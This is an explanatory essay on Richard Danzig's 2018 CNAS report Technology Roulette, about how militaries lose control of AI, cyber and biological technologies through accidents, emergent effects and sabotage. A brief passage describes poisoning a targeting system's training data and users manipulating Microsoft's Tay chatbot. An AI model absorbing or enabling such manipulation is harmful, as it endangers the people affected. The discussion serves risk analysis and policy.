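# Technology Roulette: Richard Danzig's 2018 study of how militaries lose control of their own technologies

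## The report, its author and the policy it questioned

*Technology Roulette* (2018) is a report on military technology by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. Its subtitle is *Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that specialises in US national security, published it on 30 May 2018.

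Danzig argues that as the United States introduces artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and autonomous systems into its armed forces, it will lose control of its creations a number of times. Loss of control, in his sense, covers every case in which a national security establishment can no longer direct or contain the effects of its own technology. The cause may be an accident, sabotage or an emergent effect, meaning behaviour that arises when systems interact and that nobody could have predicted from any one of them alone. He wrote for the national security community, whose work is to keep American technology ahead of everyone else's.

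### The author, the launch and the money

Danzig was one of those people. He trained as a lawyer at Yale, earned a doctorate at Oxford and taught law at Stanford before he joined the Pentagon. He served as Under Secretary of the Navy from 1993 to 1997 and as Secretary from November 1998 to January 2001, and he advised Barack Obama on national security during the 2007–08 campaign. According to *Richard J. Danzig*, his profile at the think tank CNAS, his main work in recent years has been consulting for US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. He has sat on the Defense Policy Board and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, two panels of outside advisers, and on the boards of a semiconductor company and a genomics company. He has also chaired the board of CNAS.

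Paul Scharre, who directed the think tank's technology programme, hosted the launch at CNAS on 4 June 2018. According to CNAS, the other speakers were General James Cartwright, a retired Marine and former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA); and Valerie Browning, who ran the Defense Sciences Office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IARPA funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies and DARPA does the same for the military, so two of the speakers worked for organisations that create the kind of technology Danzig was worried about. Danzig himself had consulted for IARPA the year before.

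Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation outside the defence world, funded the report. In August 2017 it recommended a grant of $260,000 to CNAS so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. It counted the grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It said that it broadly agreed with Danzig that the national security community should think more about accidents and emergent risks, and that his experience made him a good person to carry that message. A later grant of $400,352 paid for him to keep promoting the report's ideas to US officials and to take them to national security leaders abroad. Although the funder had its own view of the subject, Danzig had written the draft before the grant and had published most of the argument earlier.

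### Superiority, deterrence and the Third Offset

The stated aim of US defence policy is technological superiority, which means having more capable military technology than any potential adversary. One strong justification is deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it will lose more than it gains. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains the connection. For a threat of punishment to deter, a state must have the means to carry it out, and the adversary must think the state would probably do so. Precise weapons and good intelligence let a military strike with high confidence of success. Advocates argue that this makes American threats more believable and so strengthens deterrence.

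American planners tell the history of this policy as a series of "offsets", in which better technology makes up for an enemy's larger forces. The United States had cut its armed forces by some 85 percent by 1947, while the Soviet Union had not demobilised in the same way. According to an article from NDU Press (2018), the National Defense University's publisher, the problems facing the Eisenhower administration in 1953 included the cost of the Korean War, growing Soviet conventional strength in central Europe and allies who were reluctant to rearm. The administration responded by relying on nuclear weapons, with long-range bombers and missiles to deliver them.

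That first offset depended on a large American lead in deliverable nuclear weapons. Once the Soviet arsenal grew in the 1960s, the American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons became harder to believe, because the United States was now vulnerable too. The second offset, in the 1970s and 1980s, turned to conventional arms: precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft, better sensors, and networks that connected them. Its best-known demonstration was the Gulf War of 1991, when coalition forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign with very few casualties of their own. China studied victories like this one and built many of the same technologies into its own forces, particularly to keep American ships and aircraft away from its coast.

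Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, announced the Third Offset in response in 2014, as part of a Defense Innovation Initiative. The Hoover Institution quotes him as promising to find and field breakthroughs "especially from the fields of robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization" and other cutting-edge areas. The Third Offset was less well defined than its predecessors. Its technologies ranged from hypersonic missiles to electromagnetic guns, but AI and autonomy were near the centre because the planners wanted forces that could observe, decide and act much faster than an opponent. Machines would sort the flood of data, and people and machines would make decisions together.

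CNAS had been publishing calls for this sort of investment for years. In 2013 Brimley, FitzGerald and Sayler, in *Game Changers*, urged the country to "redouble its focus on sustaining technological dominance". Two years later Brimley (2015), in *While We Can*, warned that the US military was losing its technological advantage. In March 2018, two months before Danzig's report, CNAS published *Building the Future Force: Guaranteeing American Leadership in a Contested Environment*, by Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so it could publish both these reports and Danzig's.

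Danzig also had no personal quarrel with Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense most closely associated with the Third Offset. The two wrote *A Preface to Strategy* (2018), a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory paper on the foundations of American national security, with nine others. Danzig took the pursuit of superiority as given and asked what else it would bring about. A more typical criticism of the offsets, made in an analysis the Stimson Center published after the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China, is that American policy treats superiority as a strategy in itself when it should be an instrument of one.

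### What military AI could do in 2018

The AI of 2018 classified, matched and predicted. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with Danzig about the report, describes armed forces that already depended on computers to collect and merge data from radar, sonar, infrared sensors, satellites and drones. Most pilots and ship captains therefore saw the enemy as symbols on a screen. Pentagon leaders were talking about AI that would sort such data and help people make decisions. Weapons that could fire automatically already existed, including the Patriot air-defence missile, which had an automatic mode in the 2003 Iraq war.

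Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, was powerful but brittle. Image recognition could confuse a baseball bat with a toothbrush. In a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the white side of a truck for bright sky. Danzig argued that military systems are harder to test than cars, whose software can be tried on public roads. No exercise can fully reproduce what an enemy will do, so a military system will face some tactics for the first time in battle.

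Danzig's examples from the year before suggest what he had in mind when he wrote about AI. Danzig (2017), in *An Irresistible Force Meets a Moveable Object*, cited an algorithm that could predict a person's other preferences from 300 Facebook "likes" better than a spouse could, and a New York hospital whose software predicted schizophrenia more reliably than people did, although the administrators could not work out how. He also quoted a survey of 352 machine-learning experts whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He did raise the possibility that states would hand wartime decisions to machines, but as something a rival might do and America would then have to answer.

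### Danzig's earlier writing, 2011 to 2017

In the report, Danzig brings together arguments he had been making for seven years. The oldest is about prediction. The Department of Defense uses forecasts of future threats to choose weapons that take many years to build. In *Driving in the Dark*, a CNAS report built around ten propositions, Danzig (2011) argued that such forecasts will often fail and that the department should prepare for the failure. One proposition, reproduced in Time's *Pentagon’s Poorly-Performing Prediction Predilection*, is that the propensity for prediction is "especially deeply embedded" in the department. His main remedy, as summarised in the Alexander Hamilton Society's reading guide to the report, also titled *Driving in the Dark*, was to plan for several possible futures and give priority to systems that are flexible and quick to adapt, rather than to improve forecasting.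 The 2018 report applies the same reasoning to accidents. If nobody can say which failure will come, it is sensible to build and plan so that a failure does less damage.

Danzig turned to computers in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), whose title compares digital systems to food that both nourishes and poisons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, he argued that the same features that give users of these systems great powers also make them less secure. A network that lets more people work together gives an intruder more ways in, and a database that stores everything in one place for efficiency lets a thief find it all there. When he presented the argument at a conference the next year, in *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, Danzig promised to explain why this insecurity is "ineradicable".

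Danzig thought nobody could eliminate digital insecurity, so his 2014 report set the more modest goal of keeping it below the level at which the country would become unwilling or unable to act on a decision fundamental to its security. He also proposed talks with Russia and China about the danger that insecure computers pose to nuclear command and attack warning, arguing that all three countries rely on a stable nuclear balance. The executive summary of *Technology Roulette* returns to digital insecurity as its main warning about timing, since adding safeguards is exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible, once a country depends on a technology. Working with opponents on a shared technical danger became one of the 2018 study's main recommendations.

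At the launch of the 2014 report, Danzig also explained why he thought such problems persist. Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security* quotes him as saying that technologists do not understand how people will use what they build, and that policymakers do not understand how the technology has "fundamentally changed the game".

The closest forerunner is the 2017 paper already mentioned. Danzig wrote it for the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of foreign-policy specialists, and the website Lawfare published it that August. He describes four ways a "technology tsunami" could undermine the liberal order: machines that know people's interests better than people do, private groups with powers that only states once had, a narrower American lead over other countries, and unintended consequences.

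The later report depends on Danzig's point about the third of these. After the Second World War the US government led research in most of the important technologies, and civilian products were spin-offs from military work. By 2017 American civilian research and development was two and a half times the size of the government's, and other countries could buy, copy or adapt much of what it produced. A leading country therefore has a smaller lead and keeps it for less time. Danzig concludes that today's technologies, "though often pursued under the banner of superiority, tend to be equalizers".

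The discussion of unintended consequences takes up less than two pages. Danzig wrote that eight nations besides the United States had acquired nuclear weapons, and that many of them might be less willing or less able to spend money on controlling the weapons. He saw biotechnology, cyber weapons and AI spreading in the same way. He was confident that the risk of a catastrophic accident was rising fast, though nobody could calculate it reliably. He added that machine decision systems built by different countries might interact and produce an outcome that no country would have chosen. He raised these dangers in 2017 mainly because he feared that a liberal state that could not control dangerous technologies would face demands for an authoritarian one.

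*Technology Roulette* is entirely about the subject of those two pages, and its tone is firmer. Danzig told readers of the 2017 paper to treat it as one possible future among many, and allowed that it might be wrong in every respect. In the 2018 executive summary, he calls accidents, emergent effects and sabotage "the most reasonable expectation".

### The thesis

Danzig denies that superiority and security are the same thing, but he does not ask the United States to stop seeking superiority. At the report's launch, CNAS described it as accepting that this pursuit is "an appropriate priority" for national security, and the executive summary opens by recognising the imperatives behind it. The steps below follow that summary, ordered so that each builds on those before it.

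1. The US military has good reasons to pursue technological superiority over all potential adversaries, and a strong one is that superiority enhances deterrence.
2. Deterrence reduces attacks. It does nothing to reduce accidents, because it discourages malevolence and not inadvertence, which is harm without hostile intent.
3. The new military technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems suggests that technologies of this kind will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.
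4. Other states and groups almost always acquire a new technology soon after its invention. Their arrival increases the number and complexity of interactions, and it puts great destructive power in the hands of people who are likely to have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety.
5. Progress towards superiority should therefore be expected to raise the risk of losing control, not to lower it.
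6. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of this risk, and there is no apparent way to eliminate it or even to keep it from growing.
7. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve a machine's action before the machine carries it out, brings little benefit, and the benefit is declining.
8. The effects cross borders. A pathogen, a computer virus or an AI system that another country releases by accident could become as much America's problem as that country's.
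9. The United States can still dampen the increase in accidents and moderate the harm they do, provided that it plans for them, designs its systems from the start to fail less badly and recover, and works with its opponents to help them keep control of theirs.

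## What losing control means: accidents, emergent effects and sabotage

In his executive summary, Danzig forecasts accidents, emergent effects and sabotage but doesn't define them. An accident is unintended harm from an error or malfunction. In sabotage, someone other than the operator deliberately corrupts or subverts the system. An emergent effect can come from systems that all work as their designers intended, without any error or sabotage.

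Emergent effects often begin with a small fault, which makes them hard to separate from accidents. In 1979 American missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. In *Machine Failing*, a study of military software accidents, Ding (2024) traces the false alarm to coincidences that would have been hard to predict. Data from a training tape entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The false report was an emergent effect because it came from the combination of these events, although the circuit failure itself was an ordinary malfunction.

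### Is poisoned data sabotage or an accident?

Suppose an outsider plants misleading examples in the data used to train a targeting system. A year after entering service, the system mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. Its operators see a malfunction, but the cause is sabotage despite the delay, because the outsider corrupted the system deliberately.

The answer changes if the outsider had no such aim. Pranksters might fill a public website with mislabelled photographs, which a contractor might later collect without checking. The data and the error could be identical, but this would be an accident, caused partly by the contractor's carelessness.

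Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Breaking Defense gives as an example of poisoned data, is harder to classify. In 2016 users deliberately taught it to post racist abuse, but they did so through the channel Microsoft had opened for it to learn from the public, so the company's design error mattered as much as their malice. EFF, a digital-rights group, warned the defence community in a white paper that machine learning is open to this kind of manipulation. It advised armed forces to keep the technology out of target selection and fire control for the near future.

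Operators may also be unable to tell what kind of failure they face. In late 2009 and 2010, centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant began to break at unusually high rates. According to a chapter published by the Project on Nuclear Issues, it became clear only later that these were not ordinary mechanical failures. The cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). The attackers seem to have wanted this confusion. They could have wrecked the centrifuges at once, but Iran would then have recognised an attack, protected the remaining machines and replaced the broken ones from a stock of thousands of spares.

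The distinction between sabotage and accidents matters to Danzig's argument that deterrence discourages malevolence but not inadvertence. Sabotage is malevolent, so in principle the threat of punishment can discourage it. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for a malfunction has nobody to punish and must cope with the damage as it would after an accident. That is probably the best reason for listing sabotage alongside accidents and emergent effects.

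### How the four properties lead to failure

Danzig describes the new technologies as complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Each property leads to failure in its own way.

A complex system can be in more states than anyone can test. In 2007 a software fault disabled the navigation, fuel subsystems and some of the communications of eight F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that rigorous testing can reduce such errors, but that error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications.

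Opacity makes faults harder to find and repair. If hospital administrators cannot work out how their software predicts schizophrenia, an example Danzig used in 2017, they will also struggle to tell when its predictions are wrong. Danzig told Breaking Defense that he would probably not call such mistakes stupidity, because the people who make them are "frequently quite smart". He attributed them to the limits of anyone's ability to understand such technologies.

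Interactions between systems multiply the ways things can go wrong. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs will never cause trouble, but nobody can test them all, and other countries will not lend their systems for testing. Danzig's example is the outbreak of war in 1914, when railways, telegraphs and mobilisation plans combined in ways their operators only partly understood.

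Engineers working on a novel technology have no record of past failures to learn from, so they have to rely on theory, which may be wrong. Unlike the other three properties, novelty wears off if a technology stays the same for long enough, but armed forces competing for superiority have a reason to replace the technology before that happens.

### Nuclear weapons and aviation

The most damaging example of a wrong theory is probably Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, making it the largest explosion the country has ever set off. No component malfunctioned, but the designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the yield. It broke apart and produced extra tritium, which fed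 the fusion reaction. According to Breaking Defense, over 600 people were exposed to the fallout.

The two bombs that fell on North Carolina illustrate a different problem. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two thermonuclear weapons developed a fuel leak and broke up over Goldsboro. Neither bomb detonated. Many American bombs of the period had a safety switch that moved to "armed" when it received a 28-volt signal from the aircraft. In theory only the crew could send that signal, but in a crash a loose wire or a short circuit could produce it too. The designers had thought carefully about normal operation and much less about fires and crashes. Rigorous protection against those came only in the mid-1970s, after work by engineers at Sandia National Laboratories.

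This record can also be read more hopefully. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, points out that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, despite a number of close calls. This is good evidence that people can make a very dangerous technology safer, and the work at Sandia is part of the explanation. It is weaker evidence of how large the danger was. If the chance of an accidental detonation had been 2 percent every year, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of none in 70 years. Danzig's claim that nobody can reliably estimate such risks therefore holds even for nuclear weapons, which have the longest and best-studied record of the kind he had in mind.

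Aviation is an awkward precedent for Danzig. It has had accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In 1988 part of the roof tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, in mid-air. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the case to argue that some accidents are unavoidable. He calls these epistemic accidents, in which engineers follow sound practice but rely on some knowledge that later proves false. Castle Bravo fits that description too. Automation has also added its own errors to aviation, as in the 2009 crash of Air France 447.

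Airlines have become far safer since the 1950s, even though airliners have become more complex. Investigators study each crash and publish what they find, manufacturers correct the design, and the same models fly similar routes thousands of times a day. This experience makes the aircraft less novel and removes some of their opacity. Armed forces get much less of it, because a weapon may go years before it is used in battle and secrecy keeps other operators from learning about failures. Aviation's record is therefore a reason to doubt that complexity alone makes accidents more frequent, but it gives weaker grounds for expecting military AI to improve in the same way.

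### Digital systems

Stuxnet was built to sabotage the Natanz plant, but its makers, widely reported to be the United States and Israel, lost control of it as it spread far beyond the site. They had designed it to damage one kind of equipment and to shut down after a certain time. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Most of those infections did little harm, because the worm looked for particular industrial equipment and left other machines running. Danzig was familiar with the technical details. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a detailed analysis of the worm, thanks him for his feedback.

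Later cases did much more damage. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) for breaking into Windows computers. The next month someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. WannaCry reached about 200,000 computers in more than a hundred countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. Some specialists suspect that its makers never meant it to spread so far.

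NotPetya followed in June 2017 and also used EternalBlue. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Ukraine was the apparent target, and the American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. But the malware also struck companies in Russia and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at $200 million to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

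The NSA lost control of EternalBlue because someone else obtained a copy. This does not fit neatly under accidents, emergent effects or sabotage, since EternalBlue worked as its designers intended and nobody needed to corrupt it. Danzig treats this under proliferation, which amplifies the other risks, but the theft of a weapon is also a loss of control in itself. This theft is perhaps the clearest example before 2018 of what he was predicting.

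Attackers do not always need tools this good. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that testers using fairly simple techniques could take control of new American weapon systems and go largely unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications (quoted in Borja, 2020).

### Why AI and organisms are harder to contain than warheads

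Danzig's model for managing dangerous technology is the set of protections developed for nuclear weapons, from physical locks to arms control. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons were easier to manage than AI and gene editing. A nuclear weapon cannot think for itself, copy itself or change the code that controls it.

The main obstacle to nuclear proliferation is that a warhead requires rare material and large factories, both of which other states can watch. Programs and microbes avoid this obstacle because a program costs almost nothing to copy and a microbe copies itself. Once copies exist, recovering the original does no good. Reichberg (2024), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Danzig compares cyber and AI applications to biological weapons because, once released, they can harm friends as well as enemies.

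Pathogens had already escaped from laboratories. According to a biosecurity study from the Hoover Institution (2025), a secret Soviet weapons facility accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979, killing 66 people. The study also describes the death of a Ms Parker, who caught smallpox, probably through an air duct, in a building that housed a laboratory working on the virus. Her doctors first treated her for chickenpox. World Health Organization inspectors had told the laboratory that its working conditions were unsafe, and its staff were hurrying to finish their research before it closed.

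Safety tests soon go out of date for organisms and for AI systems that continue to learn. Organisms mutate, and the AI system may no longer behave like the version that passed its tests. A warhead, by contrast, stays as its engineers left it unless it decays or someone modifies it.

The third difference is that computers supply the information behind decisions. Breaking Defense observes that commanders already depend on them for their picture of the battlefield, whereas nobody uses a nuclear weapon to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The article gives the hypothetical example of a cybersecurity AI that blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. A fault in a system that informs a president can therefore do harm far from the system itself, by sending working warheads to the wrong country.

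Military AI is also harder to distinguish from civilian technology than missiles are. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and predicts that many countries and some violent groups will develop it. Inspectors who can count missiles would have trouble telling a military algorithm from a commercial one.

Danzig's comparison is strongest for organisms. Unlike the makers of warheads or microbes, software makers can give their product an expiry date, as Stuxnet's did, and can correct a fault on thousands of machines within hours if the owners install the update. WannaCry spread so widely because many owners had not installed one. Software is easier to repair than a warhead but harder to recall, and which difference matters more depends on who has the copies.

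### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Sociologists had been arguing for decades about whether people can run hazardous systems safely. The pessimistic position comes from Perrow (1984), who argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are a normal feature of nuclear power, nuclear weapons, aerospace, petrochemicals and recombinant DNA. Danzig's list of worrying technologies overlaps heavily with Perrow's.

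Perrow's book opens with a bad morning, retold in Psych Safety's summary, *Normal Accidents*. Someone with an interview to get to finds the coffee pot broken, then locks the car keys indoors. A neighbour could lend a car, but its generator has failed, and the buses are on strike. The person misses the interview, although each failure was minor and had a backup. Perrow attributes this to the way the failures were connected rather than to any one of them.

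He identified two conditions that make this kind of accident inevitable. One is interactive complexity, in which separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, in which one event leads directly to the next, with little time or room for operators to step in. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) explains that a loosely coupled system can absorb a failure, while in a tightly coupled one the effects can quickly become uncontrollable.

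Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem, because the two conditions require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central authority, since a small mishap can become a disaster before people have time to confer, while complexity requires local authority, since only the people closest to the equipment understand what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help either, because they add parts and connections, and an alarming number of accidents began in the safety devices themselves.

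The optimistic position grew out of fieldwork by the political scientists Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte and the psychologist Karlene Roberts on an aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. They called the ship a "self-designing high-reliability organization", in a study that Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes as a classic. Later research looked at nuclear submarines and similar organisations. They defer to the people with the most expertise, study their failures closely and let authority move between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. If they can really do that, Perrow's dilemma disappears.

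Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow predicts that accidents will happen sooner or later, so a long run without one does not prove him wrong. High-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to know whether those organisations' habits explain their records or whether others with the same habits were less lucky. The two theories are also compatible, since an aircraft carrier can operate safely for decades and still have a system accident. Ding adds that many of these studies looked at military work outside combat, where safety had little competition from the other goals that are always present in war.

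Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the choice between the two. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that organisational factors play a part in almost all accidents. Her approach treats safety as keeping a system within limits, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI. Controls can weaken long before anything goes wrong, and the weaknesses build up until some event sets off the failure. Investigators who concentrate on that event miss the decisions that weakened the controls. Regular audits, and checks whenever someone changes the system, can find the weaknesses earlier.

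Leveson is not much more hopeful than Perrow that the Pentagon will do this. In a 2024 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, she doubted that the department would remove unnecessary complexity from its most important nuclear systems, given its "headlong plunge" towards more of it. She also argued that major disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the Fukushima meltdowns resulted at least as much from poor management as from technical flaws.

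### Ding's alternative: accidents that begin in procurement

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both sociological theories start too late, because they mostly cover what happens after an armed force begins using a system. By then a contractor has made most of the decisions that affect safety. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90 percent of those decisions are made at the concept stage.

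American military software usually followed a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users try it out near the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents because it produces confusing controls, hides faults that would show up if the developers knew how people would really use the system, and lets users find faults only when changing the design has become too slow and expensive.

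His shortest example is the Scud missile that struck an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery there failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that this was not a "normal accident", since people understood the cause and had the remedy.

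The first of the longer cases is the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Years earlier Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had demanded an indicator showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He ended up screaming at his boss, but the display never got the indicator, so crews had to compare readings and do the arithmetic themselves during combat. The Navy's official investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

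This case also gives some support to Perrow's theory. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number while its old number passed to an American aircraft that was landing elsewhere. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard about the wrong aircraft. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically, or at least added an alert.

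Danzig finds a similar pattern in the three friendly fire incidents involving Patriot batteries in 2003, and in the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the sailors became confused about who had control. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts while modernising the system. When it later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. A high-reliability theorist would point out that the sailors were also exhausted and poorly trained.

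Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house unit that works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the surge in flights overloaded the program, the unit made several corrections within 12 hours. The military directed 2,627 flights during the operation and evacuated more than 120,000 people.

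Four American cases can show how bad procurement leads to accidents, but not how often it does. The Pentagon used the waterfall model for most of its software, so many systems built that way presumably never had a serious accident. Kessel Run is the only case that used a different method, and Ding acknowledges that it covers a single mission. He also doubts that continuous updating suits nuclear command and control.

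Ding's study, if anything, supports Danzig's premise that these technologies will produce accidents, because known faults went uncorrected for years and the contractors who profit from the old method have little incentive to change. But it weakens Danzig's claim that there is no apparent way to keep the risk from growing. Some of the risk comes from ordinary decisions about contracts and testing, which a government can change. Ding agrees with Danzig that the time to deal with failure is during design.

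Ding's remedy works best on accidents that begin inside one organisation. Developers of a navigation system can consult the sailors who will use it, but not the operators of a Chinese system it may one day interact with, or a saboteur studying both systems.

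## Why technological superiority does not reduce accidents

Better procurement would make American weapons safer, but it would do nothing about the weapons of other countries, which are central to Danzig's argument.

### Deterrence needs a decision to influence

Threats work by changing people's decisions, so they cannot deter accidents, which nobody chooses to have. At the study's launch, CNAS applied this point to accidents and emergent effects but not to sabotage, which threats can sometimes deter.

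Superiority could still prevent some accidents indirectly, through deterrence. A government that expects retaliation for anything its weapons do, even by mistake, has a good reason to keep them under control. Deterrence may also prevent a war, and with it accidents such as the Patriot friendly fire incidents of 2003.

Deterrence could also cause accidents. A threat is believable only if forces are ready to carry it out, and forces at high readiness have less time to discover that a warning is false. An accident can even start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. According to *Machine Failing*, a mishap at sea may be among the most likely triggers of fighting between American and Chinese forces. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, adds that autonomous weapons may make attacks harder to trace. Victims might then strike back at the wrong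 people, and the threat of punishment would become less effective even against deliberate attacks.

### A worked example

The following example is not Danzig's, and its figures are invented. Suppose the leading country has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a serious accident with a new technology. Four followers spend less on safety, and each has a 2 percent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.995 × 0.98⁴, or about 0.918, so the chance of at least one is about 8.2 percent.

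If the leader halves its own risk, the total falls only from 8.2 percent to about 8.0 percent, whereas it falls to 4.4 percent if the four followers halve theirs instead. Adding a fifth follower with a 2 percent risk would raise the total from 8.2 to 10.1 percent, an increase about eight times as large as the reduction from halving the leader's risk. A country can therefore make its own arsenal safer while the total risk rises, which is why Danzig wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents.

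These percentages cover only accidents that begin inside one country. Interactions between countries' systems add to the risk, and they grow faster than the number of systems because n systems form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Suppose each of the five countries fields 20 systems. The leader could in principle test the 190 pairs among its own systems. But all hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and 4,000 of these join systems from two different countries, so no country can test them alone. The formula also leaves out accidents that involve three or more systems.

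Real accidents would not be independent either. A follower that copies a design also copies its flaws, so one flaw could cause accidents in several countries at once. The chance of at least one accident in a given year would be 8.5 percent, the sum of the five risks, if the five countries' accidents never coincided, and 2 percent if they coincided as often as the figures allow. The average number of accidents is the same in both cases, so the years with accidents would be much worse in the second. Assuming independence therefore puts the chance near the top of this range and understates how bad the worst years could be.

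Treating the risks as independent also ignores how countries react to each other. An accident in one country might frighten the others into taking more care, but a leader's progress might frighten them into hurrying. If hurrying raised each of the four followers' risk from 2 percent to 3 percent, the chance of at least one accident would be 11.5 percent even if the leader had eliminated its own accidents.

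### Why nobody knows the real figures

Danzig denies that anyone can reliably estimate the numbers that such a calculation requires. Paul Scharre, who hosted the report's launch, later gave a good reason for this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), observing that engineers may know the accident rate of a mature technology, but not of one they are still developing. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members. The Department of Defense hadn't calculated that the aircraft was worth 30 lives, because it didn't know how many people would die.

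When organisations do estimate risk, their estimates are likely to be too low. Scharre warns that institutions can distort their own perception of risk, which sociologists have cited as a cause of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several reasons to expect this in the US military, including a "can-do" culture, a habit of underestimating how long projects will take, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding.

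FAS's *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 Sandia report on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. Choosing an acceptable probability is much easier than showing that a weapon meets it, and weapons did not have rigorous protection against fires and crashes until almost two decades later.

Forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. In a survey by Open Nuclear Network (2024), the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent. The median was 1 percent among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and 10 percent among the American public. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a summary of the results, defines a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths. Although most of this disagreement is about war rather than accidents, it shows how far apart informed people can be about a technology with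 eight decades of history, and a technology that no army has yet used should be harder to judge.

Danzig is nevertheless confident that the risk will rise. This doesn't follow from arithmetic alone. In the example, if the number of followers doubled to eight while each halved its risk, the total would stay at 8.2 percent. Airlines did better than that, since flying became safer as it spread. Danzig is in effect predicting that safety will improve more slowly than the technology spreads, which depends on how fast it spreads and how careful the new owners are.

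### How quickly do military technologies spread?

Danzig thinks military technologies spread quickly. He told Breaking Defense that even when the United States is first, it can't assume that it and its allies will keep a monopoly, and he gave the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as evidence. His report also reproduces a checklist that IARPA's director used before starting new programmes. Its questions include how long a major competitor would need to weaponise the technology after learning of it, and whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone leaked, stole or copied it.

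The idea is older than AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science secret succeed only briefly, "lasting perhaps half a decade". He also doubted that anyone could suppress the harmful parts of technology and keep the useful ones, because the two are so closely connected.

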